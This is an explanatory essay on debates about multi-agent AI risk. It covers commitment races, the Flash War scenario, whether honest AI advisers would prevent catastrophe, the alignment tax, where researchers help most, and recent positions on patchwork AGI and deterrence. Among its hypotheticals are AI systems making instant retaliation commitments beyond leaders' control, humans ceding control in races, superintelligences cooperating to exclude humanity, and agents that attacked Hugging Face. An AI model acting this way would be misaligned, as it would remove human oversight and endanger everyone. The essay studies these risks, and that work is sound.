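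Clifton agreed that much of the thinking can wait until highly capable assistants exist. But human overseers will still have to decide how to use those assistants in difficult bargaining problems, including which commitments to make. He thought some of these problems would differ in kind from those of human geopolitics. He also saw little reason to be confident that early AI systems and their overseers would think clearly enough about them unless someone had already laid the conceptual groundwork.

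In the theory of commitment races, the order of events matters. If a state's first capable system binds itself to reject any offer below 60, a wiser successor may understand the mistake and be unable to undo it. However, a commitment can leave room for later advice. Clifton suggested committing to follow a given bargaining procedure unless the other side offers reasons that convince a trusted part of the program that generates and examines arguments. He acknowledged that he did not know how to build this. An opponent would also have a strong incentive to find arguments that were convincing but wrong.

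Some work may be impossible to hand over to AI systems. If people lose control of these systems early on, nobody will be able to ask them for help with cooperation. Clifton thought researchers might still be able to make conflicts among such systems less destructive, and so avoid outcomes worse than extinction. This follows from the concern about extreme suffering that motivates the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda.

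### Would honest advisers give enough warning?

Carl Shulman, who had earlier helped model races between AI developers, argued that aligned systems would prevent the disasters Critch describes even if they only gave honest advice. His argument requires only modest alignment, enough that a government's own AI would not lie to it about a coming extermination. Superintelligent advisers would then tell the leaders of the major powers that conflict or unregulated AI could kill them along with everyone else.

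Those powers could act on the warning. Shulman put the annual output of the United States at over $20 trillion, or over $40 trillion with its NATO allies and Japan. He put China's at over $14 trillion and the world's at over $130 trillion, and noted that AI and computing are even more concentrated. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. They are few enough to bargain and rich enough to give up some growth and still stay ahead of everyone else.

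Within a country, advisers could also help the government stop a company or its products from overthrowing the state. Shulman concluded that Critch's stories about competing boards are very hard to bring about without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments. In a later interview, he suggested that advice from AI systems could become hard to ignore once experience showed that following it was wise. A leader who refused to seek it would then seem dishonest, like someone falsifying accounts, rather than merely mistaken.

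Clifton answered with a revised version of Critch's Flash War, in which no one lies and no one knowingly takes an enormous risk:

1. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are extremely competent in this field.
2. The systems, which are mostly trying to do what the leaders want, commit themselves to retaliate almost instantly. They tell the leaders about these commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that the strategy is the best available and will not end in catastrophe.
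3. Something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene effectively, or they decide that their best hope is to keep relying on the systems.
4. The systems bargain badly and remain unsure how determined the other side is, so they fight until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

Shulman found the delegation the least plausible part of this story, because leaders would have to give complete and irreversible control to systems that were not up to the job. An AI system trusted to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting a nuclear war. Bargaining problems could still lead to mutual destruction, he wrote, but on average it shouldn't surprise leaders, because the systems would have given them well-calibrated forecasts.

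Clifton was less sure. Leaders who see a system outperform people in many fields may conclude that it does so in this one too, and competition may tempt them to deploy it before checking. Governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders can take back control, they may not want to once a war has begun, for fear of putting themselves at a decisive disadvantage.

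He also pointed out that if leaders do judge their systems' competence correctly, earlier research on cooperation may be the reason. To make that judgment, they would need simulations that test how the systems behave in a conflict, and tools to examine how one AI system reasons about another. In that case, Shulman's optimism would depend partly on the research whose value he doubted.

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models readily used tactical nuclear weapons, which suggests that general skill is poor evidence of skill in a crisis. However, those models were far weaker than the advisers Shulman had in mind, and they were playing to win a game.

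A good forecast also helps only if it changes what leaders do. Suppose an adviser correctly puts the chance of a catastrophic war at 2% a year under the current policy. A government that expects to lose badly if it backs down might accept that risk every year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such war would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Shulman thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers.

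Another commenter argued that leaders will pull back from the worst outcomes if they treat advanced AI as they have treated nuclear weapons, but will do too little if they treat it as they have treated climate change. The many nuclear near misses may be evidence of how strong the pressure to pull back is, but a run of luck could also explain why none of them led to nuclear war.

Shulman acknowledged that it would weaken his argument if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers, in AI itself or in weapons of mass destruction, before the great powers could stop them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a later forum post, describes this as a likely result of solving alignment. In its scenario, the number of systems that obey their owners and can improve themselves grows until one owner gives an order that causes a disaster. To prevent this, whoever was ahead would have to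 use the lead to stop such systems from spreading. According to the post, private developers probably would not dare to try, and governments would probably be more willing, but with a greater risk of escalation to nuclear war.

### How much of the risk did Critch attribute to races?

During this exchange, Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to give up human control over AI. Shulman gave no percentage. Critch put the probability of extinction after such a race at 10% or more, and of a single-power takeover at about 3% or less. These were his own estimates in 2021, given as prices at which he would bet in a prediction market, and he did not derive them from a model.

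We can't tell from the two numbers how much of the risk comes from interaction failures. Shulman replied that rogue software from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility, but that it could arise through poor alignment. One developer might cut corners and release a system that outcompetes those of more careful developers, or a fault in one leading developer's software might spread to many products. Both cases could count towards Critch's 10%, because competition would have led people to give up control, but reliable single-agent alignment would make them much less likely.

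Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk". Replying to Christiano under his earlier post, Critch assigned the largest single share of his probability of existential failure to problems other than systems being misaligned with their users or creators. He thought that to reduce the total risk below 3% or 1%, developers had to build systems that fit into society from the start and whose structure lets outsiders see that they are fair and beneficial. In his view, giving everyone a more powerful and obedient assistant could just as easily speed society towards a destructive outcome.

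### Which cost makes people give up control?

Christiano's case depended on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep human values in a competitive world. He had argued, when discussing savings rates, that providing for people takes a tiny share of a rich economy. If so, the main disadvantage left is that making systems aligned may leave them slower or less capable than unaligned ones. Alignment researchers often call this the *alignment tax*. Christiano argued that reducing it is the easiest way to make progress. He thought the pressures Critch described were too weak to matter unless single-agent alignment turned out to be hard.

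Critch replied that coordination also takes effort, and that by default it would take a lot among systems able to race to the bottom. Both positions fit the earlier game in which companies decide whether to drop their boards' check-ins. A company drops them if the business it gains, g, exceeds the harm from worse decisions, x. With g = 5 and x = 2, every company drops them.

Alignment research could make check-ins so quick that a company gains only 1 by skipping them. An enforceable agreement could instead leave g at 5 and impose a penalty of 4, so that skipping them is worth 5 − 2 − 4 = −1. Either change is enough to make skipping check-ins a losing choice. Each company can adopt quicker check-ins without anyone else's consent. An agreement works even if check-ins stay slow, but the companies or their governments have to reach it and police it.

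Christiano thought that coordination problems among reasonably aligned AI systems would be very similar to those among people, so he expected more from helping existing people and institutions coordinate than from multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice, the fields Critch had promoted. Critch agreed that helping existing institutions was valuable but thought Christiano underestimated what technical ideas could contribute. He gave the example of blockchains, which let people make contracts that software carries out automatically in full view of both sides.

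Shulman also doubted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would help much. He thought that aligned systems could do such work once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems came earlier, between the humans developing AI. One such problem is a race between two laboratories, which has to be solved before a superintelligent system exists to advise them.

### Does progress on alignment bring the danger forward?

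Critch also worried that alignment research would mainly get systems released sooner, before anyone had worked out how to govern many of them together.

One commenter on the 2020 post pointed out that alignment research also has benefits to set against this:

- Companies may otherwise release systems with slipshod alignment, which do things that nobody wants and endanger everyone. If better methods exist, governments can more easily demand that companies use them.
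- Some tools for cooperation may require alignment. A system that drafts an agreement between two people, within limits set by a third, has to understand and faithfully pursue what each of them wants.

This commenter would have accepted Critch's claim if alignment were so easy that any product that could pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits also would not end the world.

Christiano noticed a tension between Critch's claim that reliability dominates a company's decision to deploy and his Production Web story. In the story, companies adopt less reliably aligned systems because those systems are more productive, and shareholders end up with nothing. Critch answered that, to be deployed, a system only has to be reliable enough to give its own stakeholders a competitive advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe in a world full of similar systems.

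An example with invented numbers shows what the argument about speed has to establish. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned systems is 20%, and the chance of one from interaction failures is 5%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%

Suppose alignment research halves the first risk to 10% but speeds up deployment, which raises the second to 8%. The total falls to 1 − 0.90 × 0.92, or about 17%. The research would increase the total risk only if faster deployment raised the second risk above about 15.6%, more than three times its original level. Someone who expects interaction failures to account for most of the risk, or who thinks companies would solve alignment in time anyway, would start with different numbers and might reach Critch's conclusion. Neither he nor his critics had data on how much alignment research changes release dates,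 partly because companies keep their release plans confidential, so the two sides left that disagreement open.

### Where would one more researcher help?

Critch's advice applied to people who had not yet chosen a field. He told Christiano that technology companies still needed him to work on alignment, and he did not want to convert existing alignment researchers unless they were naturally interested. But if another person with Christiano's abilities came along, Critch thought they would do more good by studying problems that involve many AI systems and many stakeholders. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

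Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story are trying and failing. An incentive to solve a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone solves it in time, so an extra researcher might still make a difference.

An additional researcher can reduce risk more by working on a smaller problem if few people already work on it. Suppose single-agent misalignment accounts for 80% of the risk and has 1,000 researchers working on it, while interaction failures account for 20% and have 100. If adding 1% more researchers to either problem reduces its risk by the same fraction, the relative benefit of one more researcher is 80/1,000 = 0.08 for single-agent alignment and 20/100 = 0.2 for interaction failures. That researcher would therefore reduce total risk 2.5 times as much by working on interaction failures, even though they account for only a quarter as much risk.

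That comparison assumes people can make equal progress on both. If aligned systems later do most of the research on cooperation, as Kosoy and Shulman expected, cooperation research done now is worth less. If this cuts the second researcher's effect by more than 60%, alignment becomes the better choice again. The figures are invented, and the actual share of researchers in each field is as uncertain as the share of the risk.

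Rohin Shah guessed that an extra technical researcher would do slightly more good in intent alignment, all else being equal, but that the person's own interest would usually matter more than the difference between the fields. Critch agreed emphatically, and complained that whenever he said alignment was not the most valuable thing to add, people heard him telling them to stop working on it. In his later comment, Clifton wanted work specific to cooperation between AI systems to get less of the effort than alignment in general, but perhaps more than is suggested by those who would leave it to future AI systems.

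### Recent positions

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone, so there might be no single general system to align before the danger arrives. They called this "patchwork AGI" and wanted safety work to go beyond testing and aligning individual agents. Their main proposal is to have agents trade in controlled markets, separated wholly or partly from the ordinary economy, with reputation systems and records that auditors can check.

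If this hypothesis is right, people can't count on asking one aligned and highly capable system for advice, because a network of agents could become dangerous before any of its members was a good adviser. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Pairs of coding agents often do worse than one agent working alone, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries that most of them would probably not have made on their own.

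Those agents were mostly copies of one model, which raises the possibility that systems from a few developers will cooperate easily. Clifton considered this in another comment. Similar systems may be able to verify things about each other, and they are more likely to share ideas about what is fair. But being able to prove one's intentions makes both threats and promises more credible. Principals may also each adjust their own copies to represent them in negotiations, which could create the differences that make bargaining fail. A developer that trains every copy the same way could give them all the same safeguard or the same flaw.

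Others hold that having many AI systems would not protect people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI alignment, argued in 2022 that in a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity, the twenty would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. On this view, the danger comes from successful cooperation among the systems rather than a failure to cooperate, and they exclude people because none of them cares about people.

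That makes alignment indispensable without making it sufficient. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of such systems, which would require governments to coordinate before any aligned adviser exists. Shulman also placed the most important coordination problems in that period.

Another argument about governments suggests that success at alignment could itself provoke a conflict. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their prediction that countries will stop one another by force, with cyberattacks on AI data centres or even physical strikes on the computing and energy facilities needed for training. He splits the argument into three claims that readers can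 judge separately.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to intervene because they fear what a rival will do with its system, whereas Shulman expected them to intervene because honest advisers had warned them of a common danger. A rival whose superintelligence reliably obeyed it would, if anything, be more frightening, so better alignment would not remove the motive to attack. A great power in this position resembles the state that went to war over a territory before its neighbour's new weapons were ready.
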